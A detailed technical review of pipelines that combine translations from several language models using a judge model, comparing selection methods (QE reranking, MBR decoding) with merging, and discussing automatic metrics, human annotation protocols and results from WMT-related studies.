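# Combining translations from several language models with a judge model: what the evidence says

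## How several translations become one, and how the result is scored

Until a few years ago, specialised neural networks did most machine translation. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, have since taken over. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that all but one of the outside teams in that year's main translation competition used a large language model.

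No single model is best on every text, and two good models often mistranslate different words. A multi-model translation pipeline is meant to exploit these differences by having several models translate the same text. Each result is a candidate, and candidates can also come from repeated runs of one model. A judge model, usually another language model, then scores, compares or criticises the candidates. The system either returns one candidate unchanged, which is selection, or has a model write a new translation that draws on several of them, which is merging (papers also call it fusion or synthesis). This costs more than using one good model once, so it is worthwhile only if the output is better than what the strongest model in the pipeline would have produced alone.

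### One sentence through the pipeline

A receptionist might say on the phone, "Please hold the line; Dr. Lane will be back by quarter past three." Three models translate this sentence into German.

| Model | Candidate | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bitte halten Sie die Leitung; Dr. Lane ist bis Viertel nach drei zurück. | Word-for-word version of "hold the line". A German would understand it and would never say it. |
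| B | Bitte bleiben Sie am Apparat; Dr. Lane ist bis Viertel vor drei zurück. | Wrong time: quarter *to* three. |
| C | Bitte bleib dran; Dr. Lane ist gegen Viertel nach drei zurück. | Familiar form of "you" to a stranger; "around" quarter past three instead of "by". |

A competent judge lists one small error for A, a serious one for B and two small ones for C. Selection then returns A with its clumsy idiom, because no candidate is better. A merging model can take the first half of B and the second half of A and write "Bitte bleiben Sie am Apparat; Dr. Lane ist bis Viertel nach drei zurück", which has no errors. It can also write "Dr. Lane *ruft* bis Viertel nach drei zurück", which reads just as smoothly but means that the doctor will call back, a mistake that none of the three candidates contained.

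So each step can introduce or remove errors. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, built a pipeline large enough to count them. They needed substitutes for human translations in 16 language pairs, most of which had none, so they had seven models translate 3,277 documents with up to five prompts each, giving 26 combinations of model and prompt.

Some combinations failed at the first step. One small model could not write the Armenian or Kazakh script and produced 375 documents in the wrong script. Another printed its English planning notes instead of a translation for more than a hundred documents under each of several prompts. These failures do little harm when the pool contains a better translation. But for Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian, some pools contained no trustworthy translation for any selector to choose.

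The second step introduced its own errors. Kanojia and colleagues first chose among the candidates using quality estimation (QE) models, which score a translation from the source text alone, without a human translation for comparison. A language checker then flagged 154 of the 3,277 winners as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were Indonesian texts that it mistook for Malay. Of 198 winners that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. For one piece of film dialogue, a fluent Russian translation got the best score from all three QE models even though the instructions named Kazakh twice. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which chooses the candidate most similar to the others, reduced the number of flagged winners only to 87, because several models had used the same wrong language and the similarity of their translations raised their scores. A penalty for wrong-language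 text reduced the number to zero.

Another loss was found only when human annotators scored the finished translations. When the selector kept a candidate from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest models in the pool, the translation scored within about two points out of 100 of the best systems in the competition. When it kept one from a smaller open model, the translation scored 14 to 17 points below them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry scored about the same on both groups of texts (82.8 and 82.5), so the second group was no harder. The selector therefore very probably rejected better candidates for the second group.

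In the third step, GPT-5.5 received the top three candidates with their scores and could keep one, correct it or combine them. Kanojia and colleagues expected light repairs, but with their first two prompts the model rewrote more than 99 per cent of the documents, and the share of numbers, web addresses, hashtags and user handles preserved from the source fell from 0.863 to about 0.84. A stricter prompt requiring minimal edits raised that share to 0.911 and removed nearly all the wrong-language text, though the model still changed over 98 per cent of documents. The team used GPT-5.5's version for only 29 of the 3,277 documents.

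### Automatic scores

The cheapest way to score a translation is to measure how much of its spelling it shares with a human one, the reference. The metric chrF cuts both texts into overlapping strings of one to six characters and combines two proportions. Precision *P* is the share of the candidate's strings that also occur in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference's strings that also occur in the candidate:

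chrF = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

The usual setting, β = 2, gives recall more weight than precision. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and word pairs. If the faultless German sentence above is the reference, candidate B scores very high because it differs in one short word, and candidate A scores lower because it differs in the whole idiom. So chrF ranks B, which gives the caller the wrong time, above A, which only sounds odd.

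Such accidents partly cancel out over many texts. Kanojia and colleagues used chrF to rank 30 systems on 1,363 segments (mostly paragraphs) that had a human translation. This ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with the ranking by human annotators, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. chrF is therefore usable for comparing systems, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two good translations of one sentence, which is a judge's job in a pipeline.

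COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. Their standard versions are reference-based, meaning they need a human translation of the same text. A working pipeline doesn't have one, so these versions can't serve as its judge. The quality estimation (QE) versions, such as CometKiwi and the reference-free mode of MetricX, need only the source and the candidate. xCOMET, a related model, also marks the spans it classifies as errors.

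MetricX runs from 0, the best score, to 25, while CometKiwi and xCOMET run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. Kanojia and colleagues ran the metrics on 1,409 paragraph translations that human annotators had rated best in 2025, with a mean human score of 94.2 out of 100. The averages were 6.1 on MetricX and 0.52 on xCOMET, so an excellent translation can score near the middle of the xCOMET scale. Scores also vary by language pair: MetricX averaged 4.0 on the best Czech-to-German texts and 8.3 on the best English-to-Estonian ones. The metrics are therefore useful for comparing two systems on the same texts, but a MetricX score of 5 means very little on its own.

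The newest option is to ask a language model to judge the translations. The organisers of the 2025 competition used a prompt called GEMBA-ESA, which asks a model to rate one translation at a time. The prompt names the target language so that fluent text in another language does not score well. A judge can also compare candidates directly. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, show it two candidates and ask for a winner or a tie. They then ask again with the order reversed, because judges tend to favour a candidate for its place in the prompt (position bias). Developers are moving to such judges. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a team replacing xCOMET and MetricX with GPT-5.6 Sol after finding that the older metrics no longer followed human ratings well. In Wu and colleagues' tests, language models agree with human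 annotators more closely than QE metrics do, though still loosely.

### Human annotation

Two scoring protocols are the most common. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark every error, grade it minor or major, and assign it a category such as mistranslation or grammar. They don't give an overall score, which a formula calculates by adding up the weighted errors. Kanojia and colleagues counted one point for a minor error and five for a major one. With those weights, candidate A loses 1 point, C loses 2 and B loses 5.

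In ESA (Error Span Annotation), annotators mark errors and their severity but not their category, then score the passage from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which introduced the protocol, found it 32 per cent faster than MQM, with better agreement between annotators. It also does not require annotators trained in MQM's categories. Computing the score from the marked errors alone worked less well than using the annotators' own scores.

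A 2026 version shows the annotator several translations of the same text side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested it on English-to-Japanese translations and found that three at a time worked best. Average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and annotators disagreed somewhat less. Under the guidelines, a score of 85 or more means the translation conveys the complete meaning in perfectly natural language, 65 to 80 means it needs light proofreading, and 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision.

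Human evaluation is the standard for judging the other scoring methods. COMET and MetricX learned from human ratings, so when they disagree with annotators, there is little reason to trust the metrics instead. Human reference translations can also mislead, because a reference can be worse than the translation it is used to score. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues found the human translation in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. A system can also score higher on a metric without translating better if its builders trained it or picked its outputs with that metric or a closely related one. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which gave automatic rankings ahead of the human ones, warns of this problem, known as metric bias.

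Human scores are noisy too. In Zouhar and colleagues' main experiment, two annotators who scored the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average. One human score is therefore weak evidence of how well a sentence was translated, and only averages over hundreds of passages can separate good systems. Rankings also depend on how the scores are averaged. Kanojia and colleagues' translations came thirteenth of 44 systems when every segment counted equally and twentieth when every document did. This was mainly because their speech translations were weak and each spoken document was one long segment, so speech counted for more when documents were weighted equally.

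Most of the human scores in this field come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006 and runs a yearly competition, or shared task, on general translation. The organisers gather recent texts that are unlikely to be in the models' training data, teams submit translations, and annotators score them. In 2025 there were 60 systems, 36 from participants and 24 that the organisers collected. The organisers used automatic metrics to choose which systems the annotators would score, and the annotators covered about half of the 30 language pairs, scoring each segment twice. For WMT26 (2026), with 23 translation directions, the organisers planned to have annotators score every system except obviously broken ones, and to publish no automatic ranking beforehand.

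### What a pipeline has to beat

Suppose annotators score three models on four texts.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Text 2 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Text 3 | 85 | 75 | 70 | 85 |
| Text 4 | 75 | 77 | 90 | 90 |
| Mean | 80 | 78 | 75 | 88.75 |

A pipeline's score can be compared with three others. The models' average score is 77.7, which a selector choosing at random would also get on average. The best single model, A, scores 80. The oracle, a selector that always picks the best candidate, scores 88.75.

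Suppose a pipeline built from these models scores 79. Model A alone scores 80 for a fraction of the cost, but the pipeline still beats the average model by 1.3 points, and a paper that reported only that comparison could call it an improvement. To match A, a selector must recover about a fifth of the distance between random choice and the oracle, and a judge only slightly better than chance will not do that.

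The same thing happens with real systems. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same method on long research questions rather than translation. Three models answered, an analyst model organised their answers, and a writer model composed a new one. A model judge using a detailed marking scheme gave the merged answers 70.98, about five points above the average of the three models. The merged answers beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by 8.34 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 6.18. They beat Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the three, by only 0.47 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.69 to 1.61, so there was no clear gain over the best single model.

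The oracle estimates how much a pipeline could gain by choosing the best translation of each segment. On most segments in the 2025 competition, at least one system scored between 90 and 100, while even the top system overall often scored below 90. This gap overstates what a practical pipeline could gain. The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so an oracle computed from human ratings is too high. It also drew on far more systems than the two or three that a practical pipeline would run. The oracle is an upper limit only for selection, so a merged translation can in principle beat it, as the phone message did.

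The comparison should also include how much computation each method uses. For each text, the system that Wu, Troshin and colleagues entered in 2026 made 16 drafts, eight from each of two models, and then called the judge 142 times to choose one.

### The three positions

Most researchers who build these systems hold one of three views, and they part over what to do once the drafts exist.

Wu, Troshin and colleagues, at the University of Amsterdam, choose one candidate without changing it. They think a judge that compares candidates in pairs is good enough to find a better one, and that comparing two texts is easier than scoring each one reliably. Selection has a longer history in the field than merging. Eleven teams in 2025 reported using MBR decoding and nine used QE, often to choose among candidates. The simplest version is best-of-N, which generates N candidates and returns the one with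 the highest score.

In *Multilingual KokoroChat*, Suzuki, Qi and Inaba (2026) translated about 6,500 Japanese counselling dialogues into English and Chinese by merging drafts. Three models drafted each dialogue, and a fourth call, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed the strengths and weaknesses of every draft before writing its own version. They argue that selecting among candidates can never produce a better translation than the best candidate. They add that a dialogue assembled from different models' lines drifts in tone and vocabulary, which matters when one of the speakers is a counsellor.

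The third view is that the extra models are unnecessary and one strong model should revise its own draft. *Please Translate Again* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In its step-by-step setup for GPT-4o-mini, MetricX's predicted error fell with each further step. The Amsterdam team borrows from this approach. Each of its models writes eight drafts in succession, trying to improve on the previous one each time, and the judge has to find the best of them.

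## The case for choosing one candidate unchanged

In Wu and colleagues' method, a judge votes on pairs of drafts but writes none of the translation. People who favour selection count this as its main strength. One model wrote the whole returned text, so nobody has to reconcile two models' terms, tone or forms of address. Selection also can't add a mistake that none of the models made, such as the return call that a merging model could insert into the receptionist's message. And recognising the better of two translations is easier than writing one that beats both.

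According to *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), nearly all the top systems in recent WMT competitions used some form of selection, either while translating or while preparing their training data.

Kanojia and colleagues offer some evidence that rewriting is risky. Even with their strictest prompt, GPT-5.5's rewrite scored better on MetricX than the text it started from in only 21.9 per cent of documents, and the average predicted error rose from 4.07 to 4.52. But the selector had picked those texts for their good QE scores, so almost any change was likely to look worse.

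Selection can still leave a user with more errors than the best model would have made alone, because the selector may reject the better translation. One study's final selector took 809 documents from TranslateGemma, an open translation model, and 764 from GPT-5.5. Human annotators later scored the translations it picked from open translation models far below those of the strongest systems.

### Two rules for choosing

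Call the source text *x*, the set of candidates *C* and the number of candidates *N*. QE reranking gives each candidate a score *q* from a quality estimation model and returns the highest:

QE choice = the *y* in *C* with the highest q(x, y)

MBR decoding needs a similarity measure *u*, which can be chrF, COMET or any other metric that compares a translation with a reference. Each candidate is scored with the others standing in for the missing human translation:

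MBR choice = the *y* in *C* with the highest average of u(y, y′) over the other N − 1 candidates y′

The idea is that different drafts tend to contain different errors. In the receptionist's message, two of the three candidates have the doctor back at quarter *past* three, so the one with quarter *to* three loses some similarity to both. "Risk" in the name means the expected loss from choosing one translation without knowing the right one.

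Suppose three candidates have these scores:

| | Similarity to 1 | Similarity to 2 | Similarity to 3 | Average similarity | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | **0.75** | 0.70 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.8 | – | 0.4 | 0.60 | **0.74** |
| Candidate 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | – | 0.55 | 0.60 |

MBR returns candidate 1 and QE reranking returns candidate 2. Candidate 1 has something in common with both of the others, while candidate 2 has little in common with candidate 3, which lowers its MBR score. The QE model compares candidate 2 only with the source, so candidate 3 does not affect its QE score.

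Suppose the pool also contains two near-copies of candidate 3, each 0.95 similar to it and to each other, and as similar to the other candidates as candidate 3 is. Candidate 1's average falls to 0.725 and candidate 3's rises to 0.75, so MBR now returns candidate 3 or one of its copies, although no translation has become better or worse. QE reranking still returns candidate 2, provided the copies score about as low as the original. In a pipeline with several models, MBR therefore gives more weight to a model that contributes more drafts than the others, and to two models that happen to produce similar translations.

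The rules often disagree on real texts too. Kanojia and colleagues had one selector choose by QE score and another apply MBR to the first selector's top three candidates. The two selectors agreed on only 46 per cent of documents, compared with about a third if the second had picked from the three at random.

QE reranking also needs less computation than MBR in theory. With 16 candidates, it needs 16 scores, while MBR needs 240 comparisons if swapping the two candidates changes the result. But generating the drafts can take far longer than either. When Chen and colleagues generated 512 drafts per segment, generation took 53.5 seconds on average and the MBR comparisons took 1.4 seconds. The comparisons would take a larger share of the time if a large language model made them.

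Neither MBR nor QE reranking is clearly better. Chen and colleagues ran both on drafts from three models, using test sets from 2024 and 2025, for six comparisons in all. On MetricX, each rule did better in three. A language-model judge preferred the MBR choices in five of the six, mostly by small margins. QE reranking's clearest wins on MetricX were with Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the three translators (10.10 against 10.86 on the 2025 texts, where lower is better). Perhaps agreement among drafts is less useful when the model that wrote them is poor, though the language-model judge slightly preferred MBR for Qwen3-8B too.

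### The 2022 experiment

Shankar Kumar and William Byrne proposed MBR decoding for statistical machine translation in 2004. Its present form in neural translation comes largely from *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022). Most neural systems at the time searched for the translation with the highest probability under the model, but probability is a poor guide to quality. A more thorough search often produces worse translations, and the most probable output is often an empty string.

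Fernandes and colleagues changed only how they chose each model's output. They used two large models that had won a 2019 competition, one for English to German and one for English to Russian. They also trained two small models, one for English to German and one for English to French, on about 200,000 sentence pairs each. Each model produced up to 200 candidates per sentence for QE reranking and 50 for MBR. The baseline was the same model with beam search, the usual way to look for a probable translation.

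Human evaluators judged the translations chosen by four selectors. The simplest used one QE metric, COMET-QE. The second, a tuned reranker, combined four QE metrics with the model's own probability, using weights set on separate texts to maximise COMET. The third was MBR with COMET as the similarity measure. The fourth used the tuned reranker to shorten the list and MBR to choose from what remained.

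Professional translators rated 300 sentences per language pair from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (same meaning, natural wording). They saw the versions side by side in random order. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over beam search.

| | Beam search | COMET-QE alone | Tuned QE | MBR | Tuned QE, then MBR | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 4.30 | 4.51 |
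| English–Russian, large model | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 | 3.66 | 3.72* | 4.07 |
| English–German, small model | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90* | 3.79* | 3.83* | 4.38 |
| English–French, small model | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05* | 4.05* | 4.09* | 4.00 |

COMET-QE alone did worse than no selection on every language pair, even though it raised COMET scores on all of them, a pattern consistent with metric bias. The tuned reranker beat beam search in every comparison, but the difference was significant only with the small models.

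A second round with expert MQM annotation covered the two large models. For English to Russian, the baseline scored 79.8, the tuned reranker 86.0 and the two-stage method 86.8, with about half as many wrong word choices. For English to German, the baseline already scored 95.7, close to the human translation's 97.0, and no method improved on it significantly.

So selection helped most where the model had the most room to improve. It may help less with present-day models, whose drafts are often very good already. Every candidate in a given comparison also came from one model, so the experiment shows that a model with a good selector can beat the same model without one, but it doesn't test whether a pool of different models beats its strongest member.

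Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) pooled drafts from different models in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding needs only the finished texts, so it also works with the many commercial models that don't disclose their probabilities. They took ten drafts from each of several open models with seven to nine billion parameters. On German-to-English texts, the COMET score was 80.2 for a single model, 81.6 for two models pooled and 83.1 for three. When they compared drafts only with others from the same model, three models reached 81.9, so the comparisons across models seem to account for much of the gain. But the single-model score is an average over the models, and each pool had two or three times as many drafts to choose from, so the gain doesn't show that a pool beat the best model in it.

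### Noisy-channel MBR

More recent work has tried to improve the vote itself. Many metrics are asymmetric, so the score changes when the translation and the reference swap places. Standard MBR uses one direction only. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, use both, and split the score into four parts with adjustable weights. For a candidate *y*, they add up the following product over all the texts *r* that serve as references:

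P(r | y)^α · P(y)^β · P(y | r)^γ · P(r)^δ

These terms are shares of the similarity scores, written as probabilities. P(y | r) is the candidate's share of all the similarity to *r*. P(r) is *r*'s share of the pool's total similarity, so a reference that resembles everything else counts for more. P(r | y) comes from the reversed comparison, and P(y) is the candidate's overall share. Multiplying P(y | r) by P(r) gives the ordinary similarity score up to a constant, so standard MBR is the case where γ and δ are 1 and the others are 0.

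In the example with three candidates, counting each candidate's similarity to itself as 1, P(r) is 0.37 for candidate 1, 0.32 for candidate 2 and 0.31 for candidate 3. Raising δ above 1 gives similarity to candidate 1 even more weight relative to similarity to candidate 3. The published formula also takes the square root of each product before adding, which can change which candidate scores highest, although Sakai and colleagues treat it as harmless to the ranking.

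They tested nine values for each of the four weights, on 256 candidates per text from M2M100, a translation model from 2020 with 418 million parameters. The texts came from two years' test sets and covered German, Japanese and Chinese, each to and from English. The best weights depended mainly on the metric. Raising the weight on the reversed comparison made results worse with chrF and with BLEU, which counts shared strings of words, but usually improved them with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words. Raising the weight on P(r) steadily helped with BLEU and BERTScore. The patterns were similar for summaries and image captions, which suggests that a team could tune the weights for its metric once and reuse them.

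When Sakai and colleagues applied the weights that worked best on the 2022 English-to-German texts to the 2023 texts, chrF rose only from 50.05 to 50.18. They report no human evaluation, but readers would be unlikely to notice a difference of 0.13 points. The decomposition is more useful for explaining why MBR behaves differently with different metrics than for improving a pipeline.

### The ceiling

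Selection can't do better than the oracle. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured how far MBR falls short of it. They also used 256 candidates per text from M2M100, for English to German, and used the human translations to find the oracle for each metric. These are the results for MBR with COMET as the similarity measure. BLEURT is another neural metric trained on human ratings.

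| Scored with | No selection | MBR with COMET | Oracle | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 75.1 | 83.1 | 85.8 | 75% |
| BLEURT | 53.8 | 57.1 | 67.7 | 24% |
| chrF | 50.4 | 51.0 | 65.9 | 4% |

The 75 per cent figure is too high because COMET both selected the translations and scored them. The 4 per cent figure is too low because the chrF oracle picks whichever candidate is closest in spelling to the human translation, giving no credit to an equally good translation that uses different words. The BLEURT row is probably the fairest of the three.

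A judge model can fall just as far short. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge chose among four chat answers for each of 5,000 prompts and achieved 21 per cent of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice. The same share in the earlier example of three models and four texts would give a score of 80.0, the same as model A alone.

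Choosing smaller pieces of text can raise the highest score a selector can reach, but it weakens the argument that selection keeps a text coherent. Suppose the four texts in that example are paragraphs of one document. A selector that returns one model's whole document can score at most 80, by choosing A's. Choosing paragraph by paragraph raises the maximum to 88.75, but the result then has two paragraphs by A, one by B and one by C, so the argument from coherence no longer applies.

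Choosing one whole translation from several candidates improves quality, at least by automatic metrics. Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this on translation between English and Japanese in both directions in *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*. Scoring a whole text at once led to better choices than averaging its sentence scores. One likely reason is that models often merge or split sentences, so the source and translation no longer line up. This would also make it hard to swap sentences between candidates. However, the texts averaged only 4.3 sentences, and the gains shrank on longer ones.

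No selector can repair an error that all the candidates share. If all three models had translated "hold the line" word for word, the caller would have heard the literal *Leitung* whichever candidate the judge chose. When all but one of the candidates share an error, MBR tends to reject the one without it, which is how agreement between models kept some of Kanojia and colleagues' wrong-language texts in place. QE reranking can still pick the lone correct translation if the QE model scores it higher. In the Kazakh film dialogue it did not, because MetricX predicted a lower error for the fluent Russian version (1.65) than for the best Kazakh one (2.58).

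## The case for writing a new translation from all the candidates

A judge that selects one candidate has to accept its mistakes along with its good phrases, and people who favour merging think this throws away much of what the models produced. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) made an early version of this argument in *LLM-Blender*. They ran eleven open models on 5,000 varied instructions, and even Vicuna, which won most often, gave the best answer only 21 per cent of the time. They expected the best few answers to have different strengths, so that a model that read them all could write a better one.

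In translation, the same argument applies within a single text. Suppose a text contains ten difficult phrases, and each of three models has an 80 per cent chance of getting each phrase right, independently of the others. These are the average results:

| Method | Phrases right, out of ten |
|---|---|
| One model alone | 8.0 |
| Perfect selection among the three candidates | 9.0 |
| Merging that keeps whatever at least two candidates got right | 9.0 |
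| Perfect merging | 9.9 |

Almost every phrase is correct in at least one candidate, so perfect merging comes close to ten. But merging that follows the majority does no better than perfect selection, so the advantage of merging depends on recognising a correct phrase that only one candidate contains. The example also overstates the benefit of merging, because real models share many mistakes and one of them is usually better than the rest.

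In their study of research answers, Wu and colleagues measured how often merging keeps such lone contributions. A judge model marked which of the required points each answer covered. The merged answers kept 99.1 per cent of the points that all three candidates had covered, 85.7 per cent of those that two had covered and 51.1 per cent of those that only one had. Merging in a single call, without a separate analysis step, kept 43.7 per cent of the lone points. At the higher set of rates, the merging model in the example would get about 8.9 phrases right, better than any one model and slightly worse than perfect selection. The rates may be higher in translation, where there is less reason to leave out a correct point.

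### Merging by prompt

The simplest way to merge is to put all the candidates into a prompt and ask a strong model for a better version. Suzuki and colleagues did this with their counselling dialogues. These are hour-long role-plays by counsellors and trainees, with about 91 utterances each. The method has three steps:

1. Three models each translate the whole dialogue in one go, which helps them keep terms and speakers' styles consistent. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 wrote the English drafts. For Chinese, Qwen-Plus replaced Grok-4. The prompt describes the data and asks for polite, natural language that suits counselling.
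2. A program lists every utterance with its speaker, the Japanese original and the three drafts.
3. The merging model, which Suzuki and colleagues call the refiner, reads the whole list. It goes through the dialogue utterance by utterance, commenting on the drafts and then writing its own version, with an instruction to keep the terminology consistent throughout.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the refiner because it had done best in a preliminary comparison, so it criticised one of its own drafts along with two others. Suzuki and colleagues scored 200 dialogues with MetricX (where lower is better) and xCOMET, leaving out utterances on which the systems mostly agreed.

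| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 (English) or Qwen-Plus (Chinese) | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, MetricX | 3.409 | 3.356 | 3.369 | 3.345 |
| English, xCOMET | 0.921 | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| Chinese, MetricX | 2.547 | 2.483 | 2.476 | 2.445 |
| Chinese, xCOMET | 0.859 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.871 |

The merged version beat the best single model on MetricX by 0.011 points in English and 0.031 in Chinese, on a scale of 25 points. With more than 13,000 utterances per language, even differences this small are statistically significant. The metrics may also have missed some of the benefit, because they scored each utterance alone. When a counsellor says "That must be difficult for you", a client can naturally answer "It is", but a metric given only the Japanese for "I am having a hard time" penalizes "It is" as incomplete.

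The advantage of merging was much clearer in the human evaluation. Suzuki and colleagues took 100 utterances per language from ten dialogues and paired each merged translation with each of the three single-model translations, giving 300 pairs per language. Five native speakers judged the Chinese translations, and crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk living in English-speaking countries judged the English ones. The judges saw the four preceding turns and chose the translation that fitted better and sounded more natural. In both languages, the merged translation won far more often than it lost against each of the three models.

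This is good evidence that merging made the dialogues read better. It is weak evidence about accuracy, because the judges never saw the Japanese. The sample contained only utterances on which the merged version differed from all three drafts, so the result doesn't show how often merging changes anything. The comparison was with each model alone, so it doesn't show whether choosing the best draft would have done as well.

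Two of the published Chinese examples show why the missing source text matters. In one, a counsellor says in Japanese that it must be hard and that she thinks she can understand. Gemini's draft kept the hedge ("I understand a little"), and the refiner's notes listed this as a strength. But the final version reads "I can understand your feelings", which drops the hedge and adds "your feelings", a phrase in none of the drafts. The judges strongly preferred it to all three drafts.

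In the other example, the counsellor asks what made the client start to think that people were speaking badly of them. Qwen-Plus's translation instead asks since *when* the client had thought so. The refiner correctly rejected this as a mistranslation, but the judges preferred Qwen-Plus's version because it sounded more natural. In its notes, the refiner also rated GPT-5's sentence the more fluid of the two accurate drafts, yet its final text follows Gemini's almost word for word. In both examples, the refiner's written criticism did not reliably predict what it went on to write.

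Merging also works with several drafts from one model. *HERIT* (Jeong and Kang, 2026) used it on Korean royal records written in Hanja (Chinese characters). Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five drafts of each record and then merged them, with a Korean translation, a glossary and similar translated records in the prompt. On just over 900 records with an existing human translation, chrF++ rose from 61.5 for a single draft to 62.5, and the cost of translating these records rose from $5.65 to $7.06.

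Other additions to the prompt helped far more. The glossary had raised chrF++ by 7.5 points, and a dozen similar records with their translations had raised it by another eight points. A team with good reference material should therefore put it in the prompt before trying to merge candidates.

Jeong and Kang also trained a single model on merged translations, so that they had to pay for merging only once. For about $3,000, they ran the pipeline on some 317,000 untranslated records. They used most of the output to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, then trained it further on human translations. The trained model scored 62.5 in a single pass from the Hanja alone, the same as the merging pipeline with all its extra material.

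### Training a model to merge

A general-purpose model may be poor at merging, so several teams have trained one for the job. Jiang and colleagues' system, LLM-Blender, first ranks the candidates and then fuses the best three. The ranker reads the instruction with two candidates at a time and estimates which is better. It does this in both orders to offset position bias. If *M(i, j)* is its confidence that candidate *i* beats candidate *j* when *i* stands first, each candidate's score is

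score(i) = sum over all other candidates *j* of [M(i, j) − M(j, i)]

A second model, Flan-T5-XL with three billion parameters, receives the instruction and the three highest-scoring candidates. Jiang and colleagues trained it to reproduce a reference answer from this input. ChatGPT ranked the outputs of twelve methods on each instruction. LLM-Blender's average rank was 3.2, compared with 3.9 for the best single model.

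*GenTranslate* (2024) applied the idea to translation. SeamlessM4T, a speech and text translation model from Meta, produced five candidates by beam search. The researchers trained a version of LLaMA-2 to produce the human translation from the five candidates, using 592,000 examples in 11 languages. On news texts translated from English, BLEU rose from 24.0 for SeamlessM4T's top candidate to 26.4. On general texts translated into English, it rose from 37.5 to 38.5.

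The fusing model in *GenTranslate* receives the candidates and an instruction but no source text, so it edits rather than translates. This probably explains why two models that other teams had specialised for translation did worse in this role than plain LLaMA-2.

The number of candidates mattered, as the average BLEU scores for speech translation into English from six languages show:

| | SeamlessM4T's top candidate | 1 candidate | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
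|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 30.9 | 31.6 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 34.3 | 34.1 |

Rewriting a single candidate produced only a small part of the gain, and adding a second and third produced most of the rest. Merging three to five candidates would probably give most of the benefit, at least when they all come from one model.

The best-known recent system of this kind is Hunyuan-MT-Chimera-7B, which Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report*, built at the Chinese company Tencent. They turned to merging after training a model to reason before translating had brought little improvement. They trained it in five stages:

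1. General pre-training on text in more than 100 languages.
2. Further pre-training on monolingual text and on translated sentence pairs, which the team had filtered with CometKiwi and similar metrics.
3. Fine-tuning on about three million translated pairs, then on 268,000 pairs that had passed stricter checks.
4. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several translations of a text, a reward function scores them, and training makes translations like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward combined xCOMET, a rating from the language model DeepSeek-V3, a bonus for the right terminology and a penalty for repetition. This produced Hunyuan-MT-7B, an ordinary translation model with seven billion parameters.
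5. A second round of reinforcement learning, in which a copy of Hunyuan-MT-7B learned to merge. It received the source with several translations and earned a reward for its merged version. The reward was the same without the terminology bonus.

In use, Chimera receives six candidates, all from Hunyuan-MT-7B under different settings. It is prompted to analyse them and output only the refined translation, so it writes no criticism, unlike Suzuki and colleagues' refiner. Its results therefore show what a trained merging model can do with several drafts from one model, but not whether different models complement each other.

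The report gives these xCOMET scores, here multiplied by 100. The first five rows use Flores-200, a set of general texts in many languages.

| | Hunyuan-MT-7B | Chimera | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to other languages | 87.6 | 89.7 | 91.5 |
| Other languages to Chinese | 85.3 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| English to other languages | 91.1 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| Other languages to English | 90.2 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
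| Between other languages | 78.3 | 82.7 | 87.7 |
| WMT24++, mostly from English | 85.9 | 87.9 | 82.5 |
| Chinese to and from minority languages | 60.8 | 60.9 | 58.1 |

Chimera beat its base model in every comparison, by an average of 2.3 xCOMET points on Flores-200. Some of that gain is probably metric bias, because xCOMET was also part of the training reward. On CometKiwi, which was not part of the reward, the average gain on the same texts was 1.0 point. That figure could also be too high, because CometKiwi is related to xCOMET and was used to help filter the training data.

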